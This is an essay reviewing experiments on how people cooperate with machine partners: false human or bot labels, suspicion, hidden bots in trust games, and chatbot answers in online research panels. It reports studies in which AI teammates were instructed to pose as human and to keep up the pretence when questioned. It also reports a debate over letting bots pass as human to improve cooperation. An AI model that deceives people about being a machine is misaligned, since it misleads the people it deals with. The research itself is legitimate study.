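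The same could happen in an experiment where the partner may be a machine. Someone who passes money to a program may be relying on whoever wrote it. If players believed the instructions, this is less of a concern in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, where every choice was made by or on behalf of a real participant.

Many online participants now seem not to believe instructions that say their partner is human. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) ran an auction with 1,395 people in the UK without deceiving any of them. Among those told that their opponent was certainly human, 61% guessed after 30 rounds that they had faced an AI, even though a correct guess earned a small bonus. Some may have believed the instructions at first and changed their minds during play. But if suspicion is this common, an experiment that compares a "known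 human" with a "possible machine" is partly comparing two degrees of doubt, and will understate how much doubt matters.

The auction also tested, in a competitive setting, the effect of telling participants that their opponent might be human or AI. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points. Both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Some participants were told that they had an even chance of facing a human or an AI, others were told which one they faced, and others were told nothing about the opponent. With the actual opponent held fixed, saying that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical final price by 6.7 points. Mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points, and mentioning "an AI" without further description had no detectable effect.

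In an auction like this, high bids cost both players money, so people who thought they might be facing a human competed in a more damaging way. Treating a possible machine like a person is therefore not always kinder. Ferraz and Houf's model assumes that mentioning a human has the same effect whether the partner is described as "a human" or "a human or an AI", so their estimates don't show how people weigh the two possibilities. An even chance of facing a human could have half the effect of certainty, or all of it.

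### Why the results disagree

Dvorak and colleagues found no fall in cooperation, although they tested a stronger suspicion of AI than Atella-Suri and Kube, who did find one. The kind of suspicion may therefore matter more than its strength. A player who may be facing either ChatGPT or an ordinary person can decide to treat the partner as a person. But a player whose partner may have asked an AI for advice is facing a person with or without that advice, perhaps a more calculating one, and so may have less reason to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

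Group size probably matters in the weakest-link game. Suppose a player thinks each other member has a 10% chance of following advice to put in nothing. The chance that this ruins the project is 10% with one partner and 27% with three. But in the public goods game, one selfish member lowers the average by only a third of what that member would have given, so suspicion of any one person should matter less in a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* also suggests that groups aren't especially sensitive to AI.

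*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which each group had three people and a program labelled as either a human or an AI. Over ten rounds, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. These players could see how much their group was giving, whereas the participants in Bonn chose once, guided only by their suspicions.

Whether a person receives the machine's earnings can't explain the disagreement, because real people kept the money in Konstanz's online experiment with ChatGPT, in Bonn and in Shen and colleagues' games. It may explain why people treated ChatGPT less harshly than they treated machines in some earlier studies. But a human beneficiary doesn't always protect a machine from worse treatment. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain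 in groups of three and labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those with the AI label earned about 18% less. They earned 16p less a round when the instructions described the AI as independent and 15p less when it supposedly acted for a human. The 1p difference is little evidence that having a human behind the AI helps, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The experiments also took place at different stages in the spread of AI. Dvorak and colleagues used a ChatGPT version from January 2023, and only about half of their players had ever tried ChatGPT. By April 2026, the participants in Bonn probably had firmer ideas about what a chatbot would advise. Familiarity doesn't necessarily make people more hostile, though. In the 2026 experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated with it at least as much as people who could chat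 with each other. Nobody has run the same test of doubt at both dates, so any effect of familiarity is a guess.

Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the disagreement. About 1,000 people made decisions under opaque delegation, compared with 80 in the Bonn condition where others might use AI. The British players were also older, at 40 on average compared with 29. With two-sided p-values near 0.05 and a second difference between the conditions, the Bonn result is weak evidence that people cooperate less because they doubt that their partner is human, though it is a reason to study unequal access to AI advice more closely. The larger experiment deserves more weight on the effect of doubt.

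## What a label of human or machine changes

The word "machine" in the instructions can change how people treat a partner, even if the partner's moves stay the same. This effect is easy to measure in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because players choose before they see what the partner does. Karpus and colleagues found that Americans cooperated less with a machine than with a human in this game, so the gap came from the label and whatever people inferred from it.

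The effect of a label is harder to isolate in repeated games, because players also react to their partner's earlier moves. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 and readily cooperated with it may not have minded playing with a machine, or they may have minded but cooperated because it behaved reliably. An experiment that uses only truthful labels can't show which explanation is right.

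To separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner plays, a researcher can have some people play with humans and others with a program, and give about half of each group a false label. The label's effect is the difference between people who read "human" and people who read "bot" when both had the same kind of partner. Any difference between people who read the same label but had different kinds of partner comes from how the partner plays.

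### A penalty of ten percentage points

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, the study that framed the later debate. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through an online labour market. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. The bot ran S++, an algorithm that learns to play effectively within a few rounds. It rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

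Averaged over both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with the bot and 41% with humans. The label "bot" cost about ten percentage points. If it cost the same with either kind of partner, these figures imply roughly the following rates of cooperation:

| | Participant reads "human" | Participant reads "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is a human** | 46% (170 people) | 36% (180 people) |
| **Partner is the bot** | 51% (160 people) | 41% (188 people) |

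The bot was about five points better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but being labeled a bot reduced cooperation by twice that much. With only truthful labels, an experimenter could not separate these effects and would see only that people cooperated slightly less with bots (41%) than with humans (46%). The bot's advantage also grew over time, because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with the bot held steady. After many rounds, a known bot did about as well as a known human.

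The label made no significant difference in the first round, before anybody had seen a move, but it did in the second and third, even after Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues allowed for how often the partner had cooperated. If they used standard logistic regressions, their estimates imply a gap in cooperation of roughly 3 percentage points in round one, 12 in round two and 10 in round three. But the first figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the label may have mattered from the start. The partner's behaviour mattered more than the label. In round two, the partner's opening move had about twice the label's effect.

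People may have been as willing to try cooperating with a bot as with a human, but felt less obliged to return its cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, treats responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate as separate parts of cooperation. But a weaker sense of obligation can't be the whole explanation, because participants also cooperated less with a supposed bot that had just defected.

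The ten-point drop in cooperation probably includes the effect of the bot's reaction to defection. The bot's algorithm, S++, starts with the payoff from mutual cooperation as its target. When people defect, the target falls, and the algorithm becomes less likely to pursue mutual cooperation. The target fell further when participants knew that they were playing with a bot. Some of the lost cooperation may therefore be a response to the bot's later play rather than to the label.

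### Transparency against efficiency

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call their result a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. On their figures, a designer who wants people to cooperate with a bot does best by deceiving them into thinking it is human. To look for a way around this, they told another 190 people that they were dealing with a bot, but added that people seem to do better if they treat it as a human. These people behaved much like others who knew about the bot.

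The advice was probably sound. People who cooperated more with the bot also tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.58), although cooperating may not have caused the higher earnings. The advice failed, but one sentence from an experimenter, with no supporting evidence, is a weak remedy. Experience or a better explanation might have worked.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with such machines must decide whether better cooperation is worth the deception. A machine can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. Orchestras did something similar when they began holding auditions behind a screen. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that the comparison is imperfect because blind auditions also make hiring fairer, while a hidden bot may gain its efficiency by sacrificing respect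 and dignity.

If everybody knew that a general policy allowed machines to pass as human, they would also know that any partner might be a machine, and the label "human" would reassure them less. The higher cooperation with a hidden bot in this experiment depended on participants trusting the label. Dvorak and colleagues' results under opaque delegation are more relevant to such a policy, and they give some hope that people would still cooperate.

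The size of the trade-off also depends on the machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The students had a new partner each round and exchanged messages with them before choosing. Some played with each other, and others played with versions of GPT-4 instructed to act fairly, cooperatively or selfishly. When partners were truthfully labelled as human or machine, students cooperated about as much with the fair version as with other students. They cooperated less with the cooperative version, which nearly always cooperated, and much less with the selfish one.

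The label may still have mattered. Students agreed to cooperate more often with the fair version than with each other, but they also broke those agreements more often. Its success in reaching agreements may have made up for a weaker sense of obligation towards it. The main results were the same among students who were told only that they would face "intelligent machines or humans". But no student was told that GPT-4 was human, so we don't know how well the fair version would have done under that false label. If it would have done better, then disclosure hurt its results, even though it did no worse than a person.

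### One program under several names

A simpler design gives everyone the same program and changes only its label. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people each play three games of 50 rounds. The participants thought they were facing a human in one game, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third, but GPT-4 Turbo made the partner's choices in all three.

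| Supposed partner | Participants' cooperation | Tolerance after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.0% | 0.436 |
| Rule-based program | 47.5% | 0.381 |
| Language model | 47.7% | 0.359 |

Participants cooperated about 6 points more with a supposed human, but the kind of machine they thought they were facing made almost no difference on average. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that people were more tolerant of supposed humans after a betrayal. The difference between the supposed human and the language model is statistically significant, but the measure is hard to interpret. It appears to be the partner's rate of cooperation in the rounds between one spell of mutual cooperation and the next. A high rate could mean that participants soon accepted the partner's friendly moves, or that they kept rejecting them.

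In interviews, participants said they had defected early against the supposed rule-based program to find its pattern, but were more careful with the supposed language model in case it concluded that they were untrustworthy. When asked which they condemned more after a betrayal, 83% chose the language model. This fits the finding that people are angrier about a bad move when they think their partner intended it. But participants had to pick one, so the answers don't measure how strongly they felt.

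Thirty people is a small sample, and each met all the labels in turn, which may have encouraged them to treat the partners differently. The gap in cooperation came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed human and 42% with the rule-based program. The women cooperated more with the rule-based program than with the language model. With so few people in each group, this difference between men and women may well be due to chance.

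The label may also have changed who participants thought would profit. One participant remarked that the rule-based program couldn't obtain money. To them, "program" meant both that a machine was deciding and that nobody would lose money if they defected. The earlier evidence on beneficiaries suggests that the second belief can matter more.

*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 1,997 British participants each played 11 rounds against 20 scripted programs. The instructions differed by one word, calling the programs "Bots" for about half of the participants and "Players" for the rest. Participants who cooperated earned 6 points from each opponent who cooperated and 4 from each who defected. Those who defected earned 10 from each cooperator and nothing from each defector. Cooperating therefore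 earned more points when fewer than half of the opponents cooperated, and defecting earned more when over half did.

The programs raised their cooperation from 10% to 90% during the game, whatever the participant did. A selfish participant should have cooperated at first and switched to defecting halfway through. About 30% did the opposite and followed the majority, which cost them money. Cooperation rates in the two conditions differed by only about one percentage point. But participants who read "Bots" were less inclined to think that their opponents followed the majority, and more inclined to think that their opponents chose at random or in some other way.

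With about 1,000 people in each condition, this is strong evidence that the word had little effect on choices in this game. It is weak evidence about regard for the opponents, because a purely selfish person would also have cooperated in the early rounds, and people may feel little concern for any one of 20. The word "Players" also doesn't specify that the opponents are human. The change in beliefs shows that participants noticed the word "Bots", but not that those who saw "Players" imagined 20 people.

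### One machine in a group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) also found that the label had little effect in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which three people played a public goods game with a program labelled as human or AI. They first called their paper *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* and claimed in the subtitle that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation. The latest version, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, limits the claim to groups whose members see only anonymous totals.

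In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to give to a shared pool. Mutzner and colleagues multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token given returned 0.375 tokens to its giver. Depending on the group, the program gave all its tokens, gave none or matched the group's average from the previous round.

The 236 participants gave 40 to 50 tokens on average at the start and 30 to 40 by the end, whichever label they saw. Groups with an AI label gave 0.4 tokens less, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.8 less to 3.0 more. Mutzner and colleagues had set 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, so they conclude that contributions were equivalent. The interval is probably too narrow, because their analysis doesn't account for how the three participants in each group reacted to one another's contributions.

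The set-up also gave the label little chance to affect how much people gave. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had given and had little opportunity to reward or punish it for being a machine. They gave similar amounts whether the program contributed 100 tokens every round or none.

The AI was also only one of the three others who shared in each participant's contribution. If people would give 10 tokens less when all three others were machines, and the reduction were proportional to the number of machines, they would give about 3 tokens less with one machine. This experiment can't rule out a reduction of that size. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

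Labels can matter a great deal in a group if people can treat each member differently. Godazgar and colleagues ran a bargaining game in which three people had 12 points to divide and any two could settle the division. All the players were human, but some were labelled AI, and nobody knew their own label. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The resulting gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

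Most of that gap came from worse terms in agreements that included the AI-labelled player, and less than a third came from being left out of agreements. The gap was largest, at 22p a round, when one player labelled AI faced two labelled human. But groups in which everyone was labelled AI earned 77p per player, almost as much as the 81p in groups in which everyone was labelled human. The label seems to have affected how people divided the money more than how much they earned together.

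Both experiments used groups that stayed together for ten rounds, so playing in a group doesn't by itself make labels irrelevant. The bargainers could respond to each member separately, but people deciding whether to pay into the common account could only benefit everyone or no one. That difference is the most plausible explanation for the different results, though the games differ in other ways too. Mutzner and colleagues recommend testing it directly by showing some groups only the total and others each member's contribution.

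In pairs, people can easily see how their partner behaves, and any kindness goes to that partner alone. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of pairs in which human and machine partners performed alike. People behaved less prosocially towards machines but generally trusted them about as much as humans. In some of the studies, the partner's voice or appearance also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Karpus and colleagues found a similar pattern in their one-shot games, where people readily relied on machines but were less willing to reciprocate. Their Japanese participants, however, cooperated equally with humans and machines in the prisoner's dilemma.

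### Whether people believe the label

A label can have little effect if people don't believe it. Suppose that 50% of people cooperate with a partner they believe to be human, and 40% with one they believe to be a machine. If 61% of those told their partner was human disbelieved it, as in Ferraz and Houf's auction, about 44% of that group would cooperate. An experimenter would then find a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10, even if everybody believed the "machine" label.

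Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't recall the label, but people can remember a label without believing it. If many participants doubted the label, being seen as a bot actually reduced cooperation by more than ten points.

In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 18.6% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them raised the estimated effect of the label from about 1 token to 3, with less going to groups that had an AI label. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and the second is less precise because it is based on fewer people. The claim of equivalence therefore applies to the whole sample, and the experiment doesn't establish it for the people who believed the label.

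Godazgar and colleagues asked participants whether they had doubted that the players labelled AI were AI, and 9.2% said they had. They didn't ask the same question about the players labelled human. If some participants suspected that those players were machines, the measured penalty is too small.

### What false labels cost

Some researchers work hard to make a false label convincing. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes an experiment in which a waiting screen and random delays made participants think a second person was playing.

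Researchers usually try to limit the harm by asking for consent and explaining the deception afterwards. Godazgar and colleagues told everyone at the end that all the players had been human, and had not misled anyone about payment. Verginer and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed on the recruitment platform to take part in studies involving deception, as 87% of its users do. Many had agreed months earlier, so they were probably not thinking about it during the game.

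Explaining the deception corrects a false belief, but it also teaches participants that experimenters' labels can be false. People who take part in many studies may then doubt a truthful label in the next one. The researcher who uses the deception gets a cleaner comparison, but much of the harm falls on other researchers' studies. Ferraz and Houf deceived nobody and still met suspicion, which may come partly from earlier experiments and partly from bots that people have encountered elsewhere.

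Researchers can often avoid false labels. Truthful labels are enough in a game played once. In a repeated game, researchers can leave open whether the partner is human or a machine and ask participants afterwards what they assumed, as Wang and colleagues did with the students who had read "intelligent machines or humans".

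## Unannounced machines and people mistaken for machines

Suppose you deal with ten strangers online, once each, and seven cooperate. Five of the ten are programs that always cooperate, and only two of the five people do. If you assume all ten are people, you will expect 70% of people to cooperate, although only 40% of the people you dealt with did. This is misattribution, and it can happen to someone who suspects nothing. Suspicion is doubt about whether a particular partner is human, and you can suspect a real person even when no machines are present. You can also correctly suspect that some of the ten are programs and still misjudge how often people cooperate, because you don't know which ones are programs.

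### A choice between people and hidden bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, looked for misattribution among 975 people in the UK and the US. In their version of the trust game, a selector can keep 10 points or pass all of them to one of two candidates, who then has 30 points and returns as many as they like. The selector gains by trusting a candidate who returns more than 10. Before choosing, the selector sends the candidates a question and reads their replies. Each candidate commits to a return without knowing whom the selector will choose, and the selector sees both returns afterwards.

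In the first study, 15 groups contained only people. Another 15 each had five human selectors, five human candidates and five candidates run by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues gave each bot an invented personality and the rules of the game, but no advice on how to play. They told nobody about the bots. Selectors met a new pair of candidates in each round, so no candidate could build a reputation.

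| In the groups with bots | Human candidates | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Average points returned | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Average return that selectors expected | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Share of selectors' investments | 53% | 47% |
| Average length of message, in characters | 48 | 120 |

The bots wrote messages more than twice as long as people's, and selectors would have earned more by always picking the longer message. Instead, they chose bots and people about equally often. In 43% of rounds, another option would have earned the selectors more, compared with 32% in the all-human groups.

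Selectors "chose worse" with bots in that they more often missed the candidate who would have returned more. They still earned more in groups with bots, because even a careless choice often landed on a generous bot. They may also have made more mistakes partly because ties were rarer. If two human candidates both plan to return 15 points, a selector can't pick the wrong one, but a bot and a person probably return the same amount less often.

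### What selectors learned about people

Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for humans' stinginess. The claim that they blamed bots is well supported, since selectors underestimated what bots would return by 5.4 points. There is weaker evidence that they gave humans credit for the bots' generosity. In the groups with bots, selectors overestimated what human candidates would return by 1.4 points, but their average expectation, 12.8 points, was the same as in the all-human groups. Their error was larger than in those groups mainly because human candidates returned slightly less when bots were present, and that difference could be due to chance.

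*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, an earlier conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, shows how the error grew. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from people, who returned 12.9. In the last round, they expected 13.7 and people returned 9.7. Returns fell more than expectations rose, so most of the growth came from people becoming less generous. The bots may have done more to keep selectors from noticing this decline than to make them optimistic.

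When asked at the end, 83% of participants in the groups with bots thought that at least one player had been a bot, and 55% of those in the all-human groups wrongly thought the same. The question may have given some people the idea, but many participants seem to have suspected bots in general without being able to tell which candidates were bots.

### Labels that help people learn

In the second study, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates could be bots. In half of the groups, an icon showed which candidates were bots. In the groups without icons, selectors again chose bots and people about equally often.

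With the icons, selectors at first favored people, choosing a human 53% of the time and a bot 36% of the time in the first two rounds and otherwise keeping their points. They did this even though they expected at least as much from bots as from people, so they may have preferred that a person should get the money. In the second half of the game the preference reversed, and they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. By the last round they expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a person. The icons also reduced what selectors lost through poor choices from 3.9 points a round to 2.7.

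Disclosure eventually helped Jiang and colleagues' bots, but it reduced cooperation with the bot in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, probably because people learned differently in the two games. Participants in that experiment kept the same partner for many rounds and could judge it by its moves, whatever its label. Jiang and colleagues' selectors met new candidates each time, so a label was the easiest way to apply what they had learned about one bot to the next. Disclosure should therefore help a reliable machine most where people meet many different machines briefly.

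The third study extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. Labelled bots again started behind and overtook people. This time unlabelled bots also did better than people in the second half, by 50% to 41%. But selectors without labels shifted from choosing people to keeping their points, while selectors with labels shifted from people to bots. Those who predicted returns badly were more likely to keep their points, even though keeping them lost money on average. This suggests that people who can't work out whom to trust may eventually trust less.

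Human candidates did little to win selectors back. In the second study, they returned less in later rounds when bots were labelled, which protected their earnings even though selectors chose them less often. In the longer study, their earnings fell with or without labels. A single candidate had little reason to be more generous, because selectors would have attributed the generosity to humans in general rather than to that candidate.

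These findings depend on the bots being more generous than people. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to several other language models, and all but one returned more than people did. But a company could easily instruct its bots to return less, and selectors who couldn't identify those bots might then underestimate how much people return. Half of the candidates in the experiment were bots, a much larger share than people meet in most places, so the experiment probably shows misattribution at its strongest.

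### Ten minutes of conversation

Dvorak and colleagues found that people can rarely identify ChatGPT from its choices in a game. A conversation gives them much more evidence. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put people in groups of three to discuss a task by text for ten minutes. The groups ranked items for surviving a winter crash, debated what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, or invented a film plot. The researchers didn't tell participants that some groups had one or two AI members. They instructed the AI members to write casually, make occasional mistakes and keep pretending to be human if anybody asked.

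Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each teammate was human, giving 1,572 judgments.

| The teammate was | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 28% | 56% | 17% |

Participants called an AI teammate "AI" only 4 percentage points more often than they did a human one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They were no better at telling the two apart in any of the three tasks, and those who knew more about AI did no better than others. Participants judged about half of the AI teammates to be human and failed to recognize more than a quarter of the real people as human.

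When participants explained why they thought a teammate was an AI, they tended to mention speed, repetition and sounding scripted, which were poor clues. Participants were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but in groups with two people and one AI, speed did not reliably show whether a teammate was a person or an AI. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, when it was a strong sign of an AI.

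The chats did contain enough information to identify the AI. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features such as varied vocabulary, positive tone and how often a speaker used small grammatical words like "the" and "of". It picked out the AI in 95% of groups with two people and one AI, where random guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The comparison with participants isn't quite fair, because the researchers had trained the model on other chats in which the AI members were labeled, while the participants had no practice and didn't know they would have to judge. People might improve with feedback on their guesses, but online they seldom find out whether a stranger was a machine.

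### What hidden teammates do to a group

The AI members affected their groups even though people couldn't identify them. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports these effects for 905 participants. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The researchers had made some AI members supportive, so that they often encouraged others, and some contrarian, so that they often objected. They measured psychological safety, meaning how safe people feel to speak up, take risks and admit mistakes in a group. On a scale from 7 to 49, the median score in the film-plot task was about 40 with supportive AI members, 35 with one contrarian member and 33 with two. Independent raters, who didn't know which groups had AI members, also scored discussions with one contrarian AI lower than all-human discussions,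 and those with one supportive AI higher.

In the survival task, people who had worked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved their own answers more than people in all-human groups did. A group member who keeps objecting can correct mistakes even while making the discussion unpleasant. The other two tasks showed no such gain.

Participants judged their AI teammates to be human about half the time, so many must have believed that a person was encouraging them or finding fault. Their mistake concerned how a person had spoken to them, not what a person had done with money. It would matter more if they then expected other people to be equally pleasant or difficult, but the experiment ended after one conversation and did not measure this. Whether such expectations could weaken norms among people on a large scale is a separate question.

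### The cost of being suspected

People may feel less goodwill toward someone they wrongly take for a machine, or for someone relying on one. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomized experiments on "smart replies", the short answers that messaging programs suggest and users can send with one tap. The replies made conversations faster and more positive. People felt closer to partners who used them, but thought less well of partners they *suspected* of using them.

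So a user benefits from the suggestions as long as nobody suspects it, and a person who writes every word can still be judged poorly if others suspect an AI. But suspicion may not have caused all of the poor opinions, since people may be quicker to suspect someone they already dislike. The judgments that Yan and colleagues collected are consistent with this, because they tracked how human and trustworthy a teammate seemed much more closely than whether the teammate was human. Participants who suspected an AI also tended to mention disagreement, so a person who argues a lot may be more likely to be mistaken for one.

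In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to act on such disapproval. They first had 143 workers count small pictures in five grids, for 20p per correct answer. Most workers could look up a language model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 people in the UK, a representative sample, each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy the £1 bonus of a worker who had got all five answers right. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and nobody else received the money.

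The next table shows the average share of the bonus that people destroyed. For workers with no access to the model, it was 9.8%.

| Grids on which the worker used the model | True number shown | Worker's own report shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, participants destroyed over a third of the bonus of workers who had used the model for every grid, although the rules allowed workers to use it. Dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain why these workers lost more than the others, because every worker had earned the same £1. People rated heavy users as lazier and less competent, so they probably thought these workers hadn't earned the money. At least half of the participants destroyed 20% or less of a full user's bonus, so a harsher minority must have raised the average.

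Niszczota and Grützner draw attention to the first row of the table, in which people punished a *claim* of not using the model more than proven non-use. They describe this as a credibility gap that puts honest workers in a bind. But the gap is under 2p in a £1 bonus. Suppose people thought that a fraction p of those who reported no use had really used the model throughout, and punished them accordingly. Then

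9.7 + p × (35.8 − 9.7) = 11.5,

which gives p = 0.07. People acted as if only about 7% of these claims hid full reliance on the model. The gap is statistically significant in the model that Niszczota and Grützner fitted to all levels of use, but people did not punish claimed non-users significantly more than workers who had no access at all.

Workers in this experiment therefore lost much more for actual use than for suspected use. A worker who used the model throughout and denied it would have lost about 12p instead of 32p, so people were, if anything, too trusting of such denials for their own purposes. People may be more suspicious where they think lying is common. Participants also judged all 13 cases in turn, which may have encouraged them to treat each level of use differently.

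### Machine answers in research panels

Most of the recent experiments recruit people through online panels, whose members complete studies for small payments. If some members let a chatbot answer for them, some of the researcher's "human" data comes from machines. In a game with live partners, the other players also face an unannounced machine that the researcher doesn't know about.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, have the best evidence on how often participants use AI in online studies. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 members of Prolific, a widely used panel, who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The members had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of these submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Although 68% of the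 members had used it for at least one submission, 5% of the members accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have. It could also be lower, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users. Enforcement seems to explain little of the low rate. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not check.

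Survey panels can differ greatly in how many participants use language models to write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Using signs such as pasted text, they estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers came from a model, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody in their survey used an agent that operates the browser by itself, and Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that such agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most panels.

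The 1% and 10% figures for Prolific are compatible because Sehgal and colleagues counted every type of study, while Xu and Malkin's survey asked for written answers. A choice between cooperating and defecting takes seconds, so consulting a chatbot saves little effort. Players are probably more tempted to use one when an experiment asks them to exchange messages or explain their choices.

Suppose a share m of participants copy their answers from a chatbot that ignores whether the partner is human or a machine. An experiment then measures only (1 − m) times the label's true effect. A gap in cooperation of 13 percentage points, like the one Karpus and colleagues found in the American prisoner's dilemma, would shrink to 12.9 points if m were 1%, to 11.7 if it were 10%, and to 2.6 if it were 80%. Their experiment predates ChatGPT, so this isn't a reason to doubt it. A similar experiment today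 would measure almost the full effect at Prolific's average rate, but could miss it on a badly affected panel.

Machine answers can make effects look larger as well as smaller. A chatbot might respond to the label more strongly than people do, which would exaggerate the gap. Sehgal and colleagues mention one simulation in which AI assistance shrank an effect by a tenth and another in which it inflated one. Chatbot use is also more likely to affect a live group than a single player. If each player has a 1% chance of using a chatbot, 4% of four-player groups contain at least one who does. If the chance is 10%, 34% of groups do, and the other members of those groups are responding partly to a machine.

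For experiments on Prolific, false suspicion is probably a bigger problem than real machines. Jiang and colleagues recruited there, and 55% of people in their all-human groups thought at least one player was a bot. If 1% of Prolific's members were bots, only about 13% of participants would have had one among the 14 others in their group. Better screening would remove some machine answers, but it wouldn't by itself convince participants that their partners are human.

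## Whether widespread doubt would weaken cooperation among people

A player who gives less to a machine that earns for nobody takes nothing from another person. The worry about doubt is that people will come to treat each other worse. Written out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. People often cannot tell whether a partner is a human or a machine.
2. Doubt about this makes them less cooperative or less fair.
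3. The loss carries over to partners whom they know to be human.
4. Punishment and reputation do not repair the loss.
5. Therefore cooperation among people declines.

People may doubt that a partner is human when the partner is, and those partners would lose out even without any carry-over. The argument applies only to strangers online unless the third premise also holds, in which case the damage extends to colleagues, neighbours and others who could not be mistaken for a program.

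### From failing to tell to cooperating less

Strong evidence shows that people often can't tell whether a partner is human. In a study by Yan and colleagues, participants mistook about half of their AI teammates for humans after ten minutes of conversation. But this doesn't show that doubt is widespread, because someone who assumes every stranger is human has no doubt that could make them less cooperative. Suspicion does seem common among research panel members, but they have more reason than most people to expect a trick.

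Communities can also limit doubt. Under an informal code on the discussion site Reddit, where bots are common, developers are supposed to put "bot" in the account's name, as Oda, Makovi and colleagues explain in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026). But users who rely on this code will probably take an unmarked bot for a person.

The main evidence for the claim that doubt lowers cooperation is the Bonn experiment, in which people gave less when others in their group might be consulting an AI. Dvorak and colleagues used a much larger sample and a stronger kind of doubt, and found no such drop.

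Another experiment suggests that believing a few group members are machines makes little difference to cooperation. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (2025), Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but some read that all three of their partners were machines. In the basic version of the game, where players saw only the group's total, those players contributed about 3 tokens less per round than people who knew that their partners were human. People who read that one or two partners were machines contributed no less than people in groups they believed to be all human, although a proportional drop would have been about 1 token for one machine and 2 for two. This comparison was exploratory, and these players were told how many partners were machines.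 Still, their position resembled that of someone who thinks that some of the strangers they deal with are programs and can't tell who did what.

Even people who are certain that their partner is a machine do not always cooperate less. In Wang and colleagues' study, students cooperated about as much with a language model that was labelled as one and acted fairly as they did with each other.

### Carry-over to the next human partner

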